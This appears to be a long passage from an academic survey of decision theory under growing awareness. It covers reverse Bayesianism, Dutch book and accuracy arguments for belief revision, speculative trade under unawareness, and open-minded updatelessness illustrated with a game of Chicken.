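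The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin also reason from past surprises, but with less calculation. According to the summary of their work in Vierø's *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (2017), players in a game conclude by induction that there are possibilities they haven't thought of, and that some actions are likely to lead to them. The players may then adopt heuristics that exclude those actions. Grant and Quiggin use this approach to formalize and evaluate two versions of the precautionary principle.

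Karni and Vierø describe their later model, in which any act open to favourable surprises is preferred to any act open to none, and any act open to none is preferred to any act open to unfavourable ones. The patient would refuse the new medicine if she associated it with unfavourable surprises, however much better it was otherwise. This is a crude way to decide, but it may suit someone who can't say how likely a surprise is.

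### Planning for a series of surprises

Planning several steps ahead makes the list of possibilities grow very quickly. With two acts and one known outcome, Vierø counts 4 states after one period, 38 after two and 618 after three. An ordinary tree with four branches at each step would have 64 after three. To keep the problem manageable, her agent gives every undiscovered outcome the same utility, u\*, however many discoveries it has already made. The value of a plan is then

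V(now) = Σ π(s) × [utility of this period's outcome in s + β × estimated value from the next period on],

where β discounts the future. The last term is an estimate because the agent uses u\* for everything it might discover by then, although it knows that it will value each discovery separately once it has made it.

Vierø's axioms also determine how a discovery changes the probability of further surprises. If the patient gave unknown effects a probability of 0.10 and then learns about loss of smell, she must divide that 0.10 between loss of smell and the remaining unknowns. The probability she gives to further surprises therefore falls with each discovery. This fits the exploration of a continent, where each discovery leaves less to find, better than the discovery of DNA's structure, which gave reason to expect more discoveries.

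Surprises also teach the agent something, which may be very valuable even if the surprise is unpleasant. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) describes a governor in colonial India who offered a bounty for dead cobras. Local people bred cobras to collect it, some of the snakes escaped, and the number of cobras rose. The governor had not considered breeding, so his understanding of cause and effect could not explain the increase.

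An agent that expects such experiences assigns each act a a probability ξ(a) of producing something it can't explain. It also assigns a single value, v\*, to having to abandon its present beliefs. The value of act a is

ξ(a)v\* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (value of a if nothing inexplicable happens),

where the value in brackets includes the benefits of ordinary learning. Suppose v\* is 80. A familiar act is worth 50 without a surprise and has a 2% chance of one, while an experiment is worth 30 and has a 30% chance. The familiar act comes to 50.6 and the experiment to 45, so the agent sticks with what it knows. If the familiar act were worth only 35, its total would be 35.9 and the agent would experiment.

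Because v\* is the same for every act, the agent can't distinguish an experiment that might reveal a cure from one that might reveal a poison. v\* also doesn't determine what the agent will believe after a surprise. Halpern and colleagues specify those later beliefs, but as the analyst's description of how the agent will react, which the agent need not foresee.

### Refusing every plan

*Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice* (Piermont 2017) considers unknown options, rather than the unknown outcomes discussed so far. Hal will need a new phone in six months, and his mother, who will buy it for him, wants instructions today. He knows about two phones but not what they will cost. If he is uncertain only about the prices, he can write a contingent plan that specifies which phone to buy at every combination of prices. However complicated his uncertainty is, some plan selects exactly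 what he would have chosen himself. Waiting would get him nothing better, so he won't pay to wait.

Now suppose Hal suspects there are phones he has never heard of. He can't name them in any plan. Say his best plan is worth 75 to him, and he thinks there is a 20% chance he will hear of a phone worth 20 more. Waiting is then worth 79, so he would give up as much as 4 to avoid committing himself, whatever plan his mother offered.

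Piermont proves that a fully aware agent is always willing to commit to some plan, and that an agent that refuses every plan must be aware of its own unawareness. If Hal had never heard of the other phones and didn't suspect that he was missing any options, he would commit to a plan.

An experimenter can test this without mentioning anything Hal has not yet conceived of. Hal writes his own plan and states the smallest payment he would accept to be bound by it. The experimenter then draws a sum at random. If the sum is at least what Hal asked for, he receives it and is bound by the plan. Otherwise he chooses later. Hal does best by stating his true price, which is zero if he is willing to commit without payment.

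The result depends on Hal's being able to write any plan at all. People may refuse to sign real contracts because long contracts are tedious, or because their choice will depend on a mood that nobody else can verify. Uncertainty alone could explain those refusals. (An instruction to buy whatever Hal likes best in six months wouldn't count as a plan, since it only postpones the choice.)

Vierø, by contrast, concludes that her agent can make complete contingent plans, even for discoveries, to the extent that it can describe them. It may want to change a plan after a discovery, but will still think the plan was right given what it knew. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because her agent has a fixed, known set of basic actions and values all undiscovered outcomes alike. Hal, however, expects to discover an option. Karni and Vierø also leave the anticipation of new actions for later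 work, so their x doesn't help him.

### Whether the list is complete again

The usual objection to catch-alls is that nobody can work out how evidence bears on them. This becomes a practical problem once evidence arrives. Suppose a small trial of solar radiation management is followed by strange rainfall. The policy-maker had assigned probability 0.8 to the listed events and 0.2 to "??", and such rainfall was 10% likely given that one of the listed events occurred. If "??" could never produce the rainfall, its probability falls to zero. If "??" was certain to produce it, its probability rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 0.71. Without some idea of what "??" covers, she has no reason to prefer any figure in between. She can still compare the listed events with one another, but she can't tell whether to be more worried about the unknown than she was before.

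A narrower placeholder reduces this problem. If she had in mind some unspecified disruption of the weather, strange rainfall would be roughly what she expected. Others would leave such probabilities imprecise.

Steele and Stefánsson argue that agents who don't suspect they have missed any possibilities shouldn't have a catch-all. Giving them one with probability zero would make them look certain that their list is complete.

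For an agent that suspects a gap, x formally completes the list. Each medicine will result in success, failure or something else, so each has an expected utility today that the patient can maximize. A sure loss can be defined as a loss in all nine states.

But the list doesn't work like Savage's. Karni and Vierø explain that adding x to the outcomes in a standard model with fixed states would defeat their purpose. The agent would need preferences about receiving x for certain, which nobody can meaningfully describe, and the model could not represent the probability of discovering something. They have to rebuild their own states after every discovery, and those states never include new actions.

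The difference matters most for forecasting. Someone who knows that the patient gives x a probability of 0.10 and a utility of −200 can predict that she will refuse the new medicine today, but not whether she will still refuse it when she learns that the unknown effect is loss of smell. Predicting that requires some connection between her present attitudes and her later ones. Steele and Stefánsson propose one in Awareness Reflection, the rule that present probabilities should equal the probabilities one expects to hold once more aware. But she will act on the probabilities she ends up with, and the rule constrains only the average of those she might come to hold.

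## Testing for sure loss across a growth in awareness

Karni and Vierø's derivation of the ratio rule involves no losses, so the coherence argument needs another reason to think that an agent would lose anything by responding badly to a discovery. Philosophers have several arguments for conditionalization, the rule for updating on ordinary evidence, and some of them do involve losing money. Pettigrew takes six of the arguments for conditionalization and works out what each would require of an agent that has become aware of something new rather than learned new evidence.

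### Six arguments applied to a discovery

The arguments come in three pairs. One argument in each pair concerns how well an agent's probabilities guide its choices, and the other concerns how accurate those probabilities are. All six arguments support conditionalization when an agent gains evidence, but their conclusions differ when its awareness grows.

| What the pair tells the agent to do | After a refinement | After an expansion |
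|---|---|---|
| Follow the plan for revising beliefs that has the highest expected value | No constraint | No constraint |
| Avoid any plan that is certain to do worse than some alternative | Old probabilities must be a weighted average of those the plan could lead to | The same |
| Choose the new probabilities that the old ones expect to do best | Keep every old probability | No constraint |

Pettigrew's names for the three possible results are Anything Goes, the Weak Reflection Principle and Conservatism.

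In 1976, the philosopher Peter Brown gave the practical argument in the top row. Suppose the conservationist is waiting for the drought forecast. Her probability that the moth would eat the cactus will be 0.6 if the forecast is for drought and 0.9 if it isn't. After the forecast, someone will offer her a ticket for 70 cents that pays $1 if the moth would eat the cactus. If she plans to conditionalize, she will buy only if the forecast is not for drought, for an expected profit of 20 cents half the time, or 10 cents overall. If she plans to ignore the forecast and stay at 0.75, she will buy in either case and can expect only 5 cents. Brown proved that no plan has a higher expected payoff than conditionalizing, and that any other plan has a lower one in some decisions.

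A plan for responding to discoveries is harder to make sense of. The conservationist can't decide today how she would react to the thought of pests, because she would have to think of pests to do so. Pettigrew suggests two solutions. We can treat her plan as a disposition, since people can be disposed to react to things they have never thought of. Or we can use plans to judge her afterwards, and call her response rational if it fits some plan she could rationally have had.

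Neither suggestion makes the calculation possible. The conservationist could work out what each plan was worth because every possibility on her list included a forecast, which determined what she would believe and whether she would buy the ticket. Her list includes nothing about whether she will think of pests next week, because if it did, she would have thought of them already. Her old states therefore don't specify what the plan would lead her to believe, so the plan has no expected utility. Every plan passes the test because no plan can be scored. The accuracy version of the argument, by Hilary Greaves and David Wallace, fails at the same step.

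An analyst who knows about pests could do the calculation for the conservationist by extending her probabilities to cover the ways her awareness might grow. This would lead to Conservatism, because from the standpoint of her old probabilities, becoming aware of something is like learning a truth of logic and gives her no reason to change her mind. Pettigrew rejects this repair because it evaluates the change using only extensions of her old probabilities, and whether they should still have that role is the question at issue. He seems right. The conservationist also could never have acted on the number the analyst calculated.

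### What a bookmaker can win from a plan

The arguments in the middle row don't require a plan to have an expected utility. David Lewis gave the practical one, a Dutch book with bets at two times. *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false* (Pettigrew 2020) extends it to any change of belief. Suppose an agent's probability for some claim A is 0.7 today and, whatever happens, will be either 0.5 or 0.6 tomorrow. A bookmaker sells the agent a ticket that pays $1 if A is true for 69 cents today, and buys it back for 61 cents tomorrow. The agent loses 8 cents whether or not A is true.

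In general, let c be the agent's present probability function and c₁ to cₙ the ones it might have later. If c is not a weighted average of the later ones, there is a bet X, and there are two prices m and m′, such that

expected value of X under every cᵢ < m < m′ < expected value of X under c.

The agent will buy X for m′ now and sell it for m later, so it loses m′ − m for certain. If c is a weighted average of the later functions, no such scheme can guarantee a loss. Every bet the agent prefers to make, now or later, has a positive net payoff when averaged over what it might later believe, using the same weights, so the total can't be a loss in every case.

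This carries over to awareness growth quite easily, because the bets concern only claims that the agent already understands. The bookmaker doesn't have to know what the agent will discover, or even which later probability it ends up with, as long as all the possible ones are low enough.

But the resulting principle is weak, as Pettigrew admits. Suppose an agent thinks its friend Jan is as likely to be on the left as on the right. If the agent hears about the distinction between socialists and communists, it will lower its probability that Jan is on the left to 5/12. If it hears instead about the distinction between social and fiscal conservatives, it will lower its probability that Jan is on the right to 5/12, which raises the probability of left to 7/12. Neither reaction makes sense, but the two probabilities for left average to the original 1/2, so no bookmaker can be sure of a profit.

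The principle is weaker still as a test of what an agent has actually done, because only a whole plan can violate it and an observer sees the agent carry out just one part of the plan. If an agent's probability for A falls from 0.7 to 0.1 when it discovers something irrelevant, the observer can always suppose that some other discovery would have raised it to 0.9. With a weight of 1/4 on 0.1 and 3/4 on 0.9, the average is the original 0.7, which satisfies the principle.

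### When old probabilities lose their authority

The arguments in the bottom row of the table don't involve plans. In Dmitri Gallow's accuracy argument, an agent uses its old probabilities to judge which new ones to adopt. The argument uses measures of accuracy, such as squared error, by which an agent always expects its own probabilities to do better than any others. An agent that gives "Jan is a liberal" a probability of 1/3 expects a squared error of about 0.22 if it stays there and 0.25 if it moves to 1/2. Hearing that there are two kinds of liberal doesn't rule out any of its old possibilities, so by its old probabilities it should stay at 1/3. The practical version replaces accuracy with the payoff of the agent's later choices and reaches the same result.

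This forbids the even split over four political positions that Pettigrew had defended as reasonable, so he thinks the argument rules out too much. The argument establishes nothing after an expansion in awareness, because the old possibilities did not cover everything and an average over them is no longer a proper expectation.

Pettigrew argues that the argument works only while the agent is still willing to judge by its old probabilities. Several starting points may be reasonable given the same evidence, and the agent favours its own only because that is how it currently sees the world. An illness, a bereavement or a political upheaval can make people question what they believed. So can discovering a new possibility, especially when the agent realizes that it would have started with different probabilities if it had known of that possibility all along. The effect is usually limited to related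 beliefs. Finding out that Jan might be a leftist could unsettle your views about her politics, but not your estimate of how many white rhinos are left. New evidence can have the same effect, though less often, because people have usually considered in advance that they might get it.

He adds that no norm governs when an agent stops trusting its old probabilities, so an agent can do so without breaking any rule. This is a large concession for anyone who wants to forecast behaviour, because the strictest requirement applies only to agents that still trust their old probabilities.

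After its awareness grows, an agent may even have a reason to change its old probabilities. Suppose you had never heard of leftists and gave probability 1/3 each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. You would pay £1 for each of three bets, one on each position, that pay £3 if you are right. Together the bets break even if Jan is any of these, and lose £3 if she is a leftist. You could lose and couldn't possibly win, though this isn't a Dutch book because the loss isn't certain. Once you know about leftists, that is a good reason to lower your other three probabilities. Before then, the bets broke even in every case you knew of, so nobody could have shown you the flaw without telling you about leftists.

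### Awareness Reflection and its four bets

Steele and Stefánsson propose a stronger principle for agents that expect their awareness to grow. Suppose you know that next month you will be exactly as rational and well informed as you are now, except that you will have thought of more possibilities. If you expect to be less confident of A then, it is hard to see why you should wait to lower your confidence. Awareness Reflection makes this precise. Let M be the claim that your more aware probabilities will be given by the function P⁺, and that nothing else will have happened to distort your thinking. Then

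P(A given M) = P⁺(A).

If you are sure that exactly one of several such states of mind, M₁ to Mₙ, lies ahead, your present probability for A has to be the average

P(A) = Σ P(Mᵢ) × Pᵢ⁺(A).

The Weak Reflection Principle requires only that some set of weights produce the agent's present probabilities, but here the weights must be the agent's own probabilities for its future states of mind.

An agent that violates the principle is open to a Dutch book. Suppose it gives M a probability of 0.5. In M it will believe A to degree 0.5, but its present probability for A given M is 0.7. The bookmaker begins by selling it three bets, each at a price it considers fair:

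- Bet 1 costs 0.35 and pays 1 if M comes about and A is true.
- Bet 2 costs 0.35 and pays 0.7 if M does not come about.
- Bet 3 costs 0.1 and pays 0.2 if M comes about.

If M does come about, the bookmaker buys Bet 4 from the agent for 0.5, a price the agent now considers fair. Under Bet 4, the agent must pay 1 if A is true.

| | M does not come about | M comes about, A true | M comes about, A false |
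|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −0.35 | +0.65 | −0.35 |
| Bet 2 | +0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Bet 3 | −0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Bet 4 | never made | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Agent's total | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

With Bets 1 and 2 together, the agent buys a ticket on A for 0.7, refunded if M doesn't happen. In Bet 4, the agent sells the same ticket back for 0.5. These three bets together lose the agent 0.2 if M happens and nothing otherwise, and Bet 3 makes the loss the same in both cases. That loss is always the probability of M times the gap between the two probabilities for A, here 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If the gap ran the other way, the bookmaker would reverse every bet.

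This works only if the agent already has A and M in mind and gives M some probability. It doesn't have to know what it will discover. The conservationist could think, "By next month I'll understand these moths better, and I may be only 50% confident that they eat cactus," without ever having thought of a pest. If she has never considered her future state of mind, she has no probability for A given M, and the bookmaker has no price at which to sell her the first two bets. Steele and Stefánsson therefore also give a weaker version of the principle, which agents without such a probability automatically satisfy.

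The agent must also be certain that nothing will interfere with its thinking in the meantime. Steele and Stefánsson give as examples mind-altering drugs and an arts festival so overwhelming that it changes someone's whole system of beliefs, neither for better nor for worse.

Under these conditions, the Dutch book enforces consistency only between what an agent believes now and what it predicts it will believe about matters it already understands. The conservationist's decision depends on the probability that the moth will become a pest, and before her discovery she could neither have an opinion about that nor predict what her opinion would be.

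### Expecting to break the ratio rule

Steele and Stefánsson show that the same bets don't catch an agent that plans to change its old ratios. Suppose you are deciding whether to go to the beach or stay at home with a television series, and the only weather you can think of is sunny or cloudy. You suspect that you have overlooked some other kind, which is in fact mist. You expect to think of it soon, and you consider two later states of mind equally likely.

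| | Sunny | Cloudy | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Later, if the discovery favours sun | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Later, if it favours cloud | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average of the two | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The averages match your present probabilities, so you satisfy Awareness Reflection and no bookmaker can use the four bets against you. But you are certain to break reverse Bayesianism, because you now think sun and cloud are equally likely and are certain you will soon think one of them three times as likely as the other.

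An agent that plans to keep its ratios, by contrast, automatically satisfies Awareness Reflection. Its discovery will only split "something else" into finer possibilities, so it expects every old probability to stay the same. Reverse Bayesianism is therefore more demanding than Awareness Reflection, and the Dutch book supports only the part they share. The singer and coin examples already suggested that reverse Bayesianism is too strict. It also appears that an agent can plan to violate it without exposing itself to a sure loss.

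Often the difference won't affect what you do, because someone who is neutral about this kind of uncertainty cares only about the average. But suppose you would hate to arrive at the beach and realize then that cloud is three times as likely as sun. You might stay at home, as might someone who already thought cloud was more likely. Someone who planned to keep the old ratios wouldn't have this worry. An observer who saw only that you stayed at home could easily conclude that you already expected cloud, when in fact you were worried about what you might come to believe.

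### Doubts about bets spread over time

Awareness Reflection is modelled on Bas van Fraassen's 1984 Reflection principle, which requires agents to defer to their future probabilities however these come about. Van Fraassen defended his principle with the same kind of Dutch book, but most philosophers reject it because of cases like one that Mahtani, in *Diachronic Dutch Books*, adapts from William Talbott. In that case, you are eating spaghetti tonight and suspect that you may later forget. If you do, you will remember only that you have spaghetti for dinner 10% of the time, so your probability for having eaten it tonight will be 0.1, and you would be foolish to defer to that now.

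A bookmaker could still take your money if you expect that you might forget something. If you are 0.99 sure that you are eating spaghetti, and think there is a one-in-five chance that you will forget, the four bets cost you 0.2 × 0.89, or about 18 cents for every dollar at stake. Steele and Stefánsson avoid this case by excluding interference such as forgetting, which is sensible but doesn't change the arithmetic of the bets. So the reason it is irrational to distrust your more aware self has to come from the idea that a person who is like you, but more aware, deserves your trust, rather than from the bets.

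Some philosophers have tried to keep Lewis's Dutch book for conditionalization while rejecting van Fraassen's. Rachael Briggs proposed that a set of bets reveals incoherence only if it would lose money in every situation compatible with the agent's evidence, including situations where the agent would not have been offered those bets. Mahtani replies with a version of the spaghetti case in which you will know, at the later date, what your probability is. Briggs's test then counts you as incoherent, although knowing your own probability can hardly have made you incoherent. Mahtani concludes that the two Dutch book arguments either both succeed or both fail, and that they probably both fail.

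In a later paper, *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani proposes a different account, on which a genuine Dutch book has to cause a loss even if we reinterpret all the non-logical words in the bets. Van Fraassen's argument fails on this account, and Lewis's may or may not succeed.

In *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, Rescorla objects that people bet on what sentences mean, so reinterpreting the words changes the bets. His own criticism is that the bookmaker has to offer the last bet exactly when the agent's new probability has the predicted value, but can't read the agent's mind. In the example above, suppose M comes about but the bookmaker fails to notice and never buys Bet 4. If A is true, the agent ends up 0.4 ahead.

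Rescorla argues that even a bookmaker who knows everything the agent knows may not know the agent's probabilities, because the agent may not know them either. Few people could tell whether they believed something to degree 0.5 or 0.49999, and a defence lawyer may have persuaded himself that he thinks his client innocent when he doesn't. Rescorla proves that, if we allow for mistakes about what anyone has learned, an agent that conditionalizes and obeys the probability axioms can't suffer a sure loss of this kind, even if it violates Reflection. An agent that departs from conditionalization can still be exploited when such mistakes are allowed.

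It isn't clear how much this helps an agent whose awareness is growing. Rescorla's proof of safety doesn't cover cases in which an agent acquires new concepts, which he sets aside. His objection is also strongest for creatures with a hazy view of their own minds. An AI system that stored explicit probabilities in a form that a bookmaker could read would be much closer to the ideal agent that van Fraassen's argument requires. Nor does the objection apply to the Weak Reflection Principle, because the bookmaker who sold a ticket for 69 cents and bought it back for 61 made the same offer whatever the agent had come to believe.

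Rescorla also argues that a loss is "sure" only if it occurs in every situation the agent considers possible. Someone who is only 20% confident that Hesperus is Phosphorus (both are names for Venus) will accept a bet that loses 80 cents if they are the same and wins 20 cents if they aren't. They could not have been different, so the bet loses in every genuinely possible situation. But the person hasn't accepted a sure loss, because winning was possible as far as they could tell. By this standard, an analyst has to test for sure loss using the agent's own list of possibilities.

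Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, points out that the theorems behind these arguments also assume that the different things an agent might learn exclude one another, and that we can't drop this assumption. The assumption fails if the conservationist might learn either that there will be a drought or, more vaguely, that the weather will be unusual. Checking it requires a list of everything an agent might learn, and an agent that is still acquiring concepts can't supply one.

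### Paying to swap there and back

Preferences raise the same difficulty as beliefs. In an invented example, an agent owns X, which it values at 10, and pays 1 to swap it for Y, which it values at 14. It then discovers that Y has a kind of defect it had never conceived of. It now values Y at only 5, so it pays 1 to swap back. It owns X again and is 2 poorer. The conservationist who paid to order a crate of moths and paid again to cancel the order was in the same position.

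The natural test is whether the agent could have described a better plan before it started. It could have described keeping X, which would have left it 2 better off, but anyone who loses a reasonable bet could also have described not betting. The agent's list included no defects in Y, so by that list swapping would leave it with 13 instead of 10. After it discovered the defect, swapping back left it with 8, while keeping Y would have left it with 4. Each trade was the best one available given everything the agent could consider at the time.

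The plan that would have done best is "swap unless Y has this defect," but the agent couldn't have formulated it. The academic who kept paying the dean could have described the better plan, declining every offer, from the start. So only the academic's loss reveals a flaw in the preferences that led to it.

Pettigrew defends a similar verdict about beliefs. Suppose you think today that the chance of rain at the weekend is 0.4, and tomorrow, without new evidence, that it is 0.6. Your squared errors over the two days add up to 0.52 whether or not it rains. If you had said 0.5 on both days, the total would have been 0.50. Because 0.5 on both days is certain to do better, it would be irrational to choose in advance to change your mind. But once the first day is over, you can no longer choose 0.5 for both days. You can only stay at 0.4 or move to 0.6, and staying is better if it turns out dry and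 worse if it rains. The fact that another pair of estimates would have done better doesn't show that either step was a mistake.

The agent that swapped X for Y has an even better excuse, because it had a reason to change its mind. But the excuse weakens if it suspected that something might be wrong. Let d be the probability it gives to discovering some unspecified defect that would reduce Y to 5. If it plans to swap back in that case, swapping is worth

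13(1 − d) + 8d = 13 − 5d,

which is better than keeping X as long as d is below 0.6. If the agent put d at 0.2, swapping was worth 12, and the 2 it lost was part of the price of a good gamble.

Now suppose that seven of the agent's last ten swaps, all involving reasonably similar goods, ended in the same way, with a different defect each time. A sensible estimate of d would be about 0.7, which makes swapping worth 9.5, so the agent should have kept X. If it still puts d at 0.2, it is wasting money through a fault that it could have found by counting the earlier defects, without knowing what the next one would be.

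Agents can also foresee that their preferences will change without foreseeing why. Steele and Stefánsson argue that you shouldn't prefer the beach today if you predict that you will prefer to stay at home once you know what the missing weather is. If you do, you should be willing to pay something now to stop yourself from staying at home later. This isn't a Dutch book, and paying to restrict your own choices is sometimes wise. A father who remembers the sleepless nights might have a vasectomy so that he can't act on a later wish for another child. But he is protecting a decision he makes while his information is most vivid. In the beach case, you would be paying to act on less information than you expect to have, which seems irrational unless the discovery is likely to transform you as a person.

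An agent could in principle detect all of these losses by examining its own attitudes. It could notice that it doesn't trust its more aware self, that it underestimates how often it meets surprises, or that it is paying to stay ignorant. A capable system would have some incentive to correct these faults, and to that extent the coherence argument still holds when awareness grows.

### Losses that need a better-informed opponent

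Suppose instead that the dealer who supplied Y knew about the defect and knew the agent would notice it within a week. Before the first trade, the dealer could count on collecting both fees. The dealer was therefore certain of a loss that occurred in none of the possibilities the agent was aware of. Gustafsson's condition that the victim of a money pump must know the whole set-up excludes this case. The agent could have avoided the loss by becoming more aware or more suspicious, but making its preferences satisfy more axioms would not have helped.

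A suspicious agent can still learn something from the fact that someone wants to trade. A well-known result in economics applies to two people who started from the same probabilities and differ only in their information. Suppose they have common certainty that both are willing to trade, meaning that both are certain of it, both are certain that both are certain, and so on without end. Then neither expects to strictly gain from the trade. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2013), in *Unawareness, beliefs, and speculative trade*, show that differences in awareness weaken this result. Both people may then strictly prefer to trade, but they can't have common certainty that both strictly prefer it. Meier and Schipper (2014), in *Speculative Trade under Unawareness*, extend the proof to infinitely many possibilities and conclude that even a tiny transaction cost rules out this kind of speculation.

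Schipper's example of the $100 shares shows why a small fee matters. The owner has the lawsuit in mind and wants to sell, while the buyer has the innovation in mind and wants to buy. Each assumes that the other has thought of neither, values the shares at exactly $100, and is therefore indifferent to trading. If each must pay a 10-cent fee, both still want to trade, but each expects the other to refuse. An acceptance would therefore be a surprise, and a careful owner would ask what the buyer had thought of.

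Meier and Schipper report that Grant and Quiggin apply their argument from past surprises to speculative trade. An agent that also notices that people differ in awareness has another reason to suspect that its own is incomplete, and may be reluctant to speculate at all. Such caution would protect the agent from the dealer, but the agent would also miss some good trades. The caution works best when the agent's only clue is the other side's offer. A dealer who can also choose what to mention, and when, has more ways to profit from what the agent hasn't thought of.

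## Testing against opponents who control what the agent discovers

The dealer who sold Y knew about its defect and only had to wait for the agent to notice. Some opponents can cause the discovery themselves, when it suits them. An agent could protect itself by settling on a plan early and refusing to reconsider, whatever anyone shows it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* uses a small game to work out what the agent would lose by doing this.

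### Choosing as one would have chosen at the outset

Updatelessness means following the policy one would have chosen at the outset, even after learning things that make it look like a bad idea. *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* illustrates it with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A perfectly reliable stranger has tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, the stranger would have given you $10,000 if they predicted that you would pay after tails. Now that you know it was tails, paying gets you nothing. But before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays.

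Such a stranger is unlikely, but many negotiations in which each side can predict the other have the same structure. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, provided the other driver sees it in time to swerve. Both therefore want to commit first, which is called a commitment race. An agent that suspects it has overlooked something might prefer not to commit, as Hal did with the phones, but in a race it may lose by waiting. The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that this pressure will lead early general-purpose AI systems to commit before they have thought of everything relevant, such as the ideas of fairness that the other side might hold.

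### The game

In this version of Chicken, a predictor moves first. Alice sees its move and then makes her own. The predictor already knows Alice's policy, meaning how she would respond to each move. Alice gets 0 if the predictor swerves and she dares, −1 if it dares and she swerves, and −10 if both dare and they crash. (The comparisons below never involve both swerving.)

A normal predictor makes whichever move is best for it given her policy. If she would swerve when dared, it dares and she gets −1. If she would dare no matter what, it swerves and she gets 0.

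A "crazy" predictor dares whatever her policy is. It need not be irrational. It may have misjudged her, or it may have bound itself in advance because of some principle of fairness. If p is the probability that the predictor is crazy,

EU(always dare) = (1 − p) × 0 + p × (−10) = −10p

EU(swerve when dared) = −1.

Swerving is therefore better once p exceeds 1/10. At p = 0.2, always daring is worth −2 and swerving when dared is worth −1.

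At p = 0.05, always daring is worth −0.5, so an updateless Alice should dare even after the predictor has dared. She then knows she is facing a crazy predictor and is about to crash, since a normal one would have swerved. She accepts the crash because always daring makes the predictor swerve in the other 19 cases out of 20.

### How a dare changes Alice's mind

Now suppose Alice has only thought of normal predictors. She plans to dare and expects to get 0. The predictor dares, which none of the possibilities she has considered can explain, and it occurs to her that some predictors might be crazy.

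She had no probability for this, so she can't conditionalize. The ratio rule doesn't help either, because "normal" was the only type of predictor on her old list. The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes that she adopt the prior she now thinks she should have started with if she had been aware of both types, and then follow the policy that is best under that prior. On this approach, she adds the crazy type to her list because of the dare, but she doesn't count the dare as evidence that she is facing one. If she decides that p should have been 0.2, she swerves.

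A normal predictor can foresee this. If it swerves, Alice will never think of crazy predictors, and she will dare and win. If it dares, she will think of them and swerve. So it dares, and it gains because she is now considering a possibility that happens to be false.

The proposal doesn't specify how she should arrive at p, and much depends on this. Splitting her probability evenly between the two types would give p = 0.5, and always daring would then be worth −5. She might do better to consider what sort of process produces her opponents and how often it produces ones that never back down. A normal predictor that expects her to settle on p = 0.05 has no reason to dare, since she would dare back.

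### Two properties that conflict

Alice might want her way of responding to discoveries to have two properties:

- Optimality from the outset: whenever its awareness grows, the agent switches to the policy that would have been best from the start, judged by the prior it now thinks it should have had. It can choose only among policies that fit what it has already done.
- Freedom from exploitation through awareness growth: no opponent does best by making the agent aware of something that leads it to a policy that does worse against that opponent than its old one. The agent's new awareness is the standard for both policies.

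At p = 0.2, no policy available to Alice is both optimal from the outset and safe from this kind of exploitation. Swerving when dared is optimal from the outset, but a normal predictor can exploit it to hold her to −1, when her old policy would have got her 0. Always daring prevents this but is worth −2 overall. The same conflict can arise whenever acting on a discovery is better overall, given all the opponents an agent might face, but lowers its payoff against the one with a motive to reveal it.

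This exploitation is milder than a Dutch book against a foreseeable change of belief, because swerving doesn't guarantee that Alice does worse than she would have by daring. Daring does better against a normal predictor but worse against a crazy one, so neither policy dominates the other.

She has three ways to handle the discovery:

| | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Expected utility at p = 0.2 |
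|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0 | −10 | −2 |
| Always revise | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Revise unless someone would exploit the revision | 0 | −10 | −2 |

An agent that ignores discoveries is predictable, but its old plan may not specify an action it can take. For example, it may learn of a rule that forbids the move it had planned.

The cautious policy in the last row has the same results here as ignoring the discovery, but the two would differ in other cases. Nobody gained from the conservationist seeing a moth settle on a native plant, so a cautious agent in her place would still revise its plans. Alice, however, would crash into a crazy predictor even after realizing that such predictors exist and working out that she was facing one.

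### The case for revising, and for caution

The Center on Long-Term Risk prefers that the agent always revise. If Alice really endorses p = 0.2, swerving is the better policy by her own standards, and she has to accept that some opponents will exploit it. A defender of the proposal adds, in the discussion thread *open minded updatelessness*, that if Alice had known about crazy predictors all along, she would also have swerved and normal predictors would still have exploited her, so her loss to them doesn't come from having been unaware.

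*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* gives a separate reason to revise a prior: keeping it fixed can prevent an agent from learning. Suppose the stranger comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. A strictly updateless agent pays forever. Or suppose its prior gives a 50% chance to a world run by lizards, who reward anyone whose policy is to act on the latest information. The agent may then refuse the stranger on Earth because that policy would earn a reward in the lizard world. Agents need broad priors to learn, and a broad prior will include many strange worlds like this one. The essay concludes that agents are still working out which prior is correct and should revise theirs as they find out.

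One objection is that an agent that departs from updatelessness has an incentive to make itself updateless. The essay replies that nobody has proved that an updateless agent would keep its own design either, and that one with a broad, crude prior probably wouldn't.

The writer who first described commitment races makes a more worrying objection in *open minded updatelessness*. If agents can influence what others become aware of, the race continues through that influence. Someone who knows that you always revise can threaten you, then wait for your awareness to grow and for you to give in. The reply is that revising rewards opponents only for telling you things you would have wanted to know from the start.

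This reply seems too quick, because an opponent can tell you one such thing and leave out another. Suppose there are also bullies, which behave like normal predictors except that they keep coming back once Alice has swerved, at a total cost to her of 10. Let the right prior be 0.5 for normal predictors, 0.3 for bullies and 0.2 for crazy ones. Then

EU(always dare) = 0.2 × (−10) = −2

EU(swerve when dared) = 0.5 × (−1) + 0.3 × (−10) + 0.2 × (−1) = −3.7.

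Alice would dare if she were fully aware, or if she were aware only of normal predictors. But if she becomes aware of crazy predictors and not of bullies, she compares −2 for daring with −1 for swerving, and swerves. A true and relevant discovery has left her worse off. She can revise again once she knows about bullies, but she may find out about them only when one comes back.

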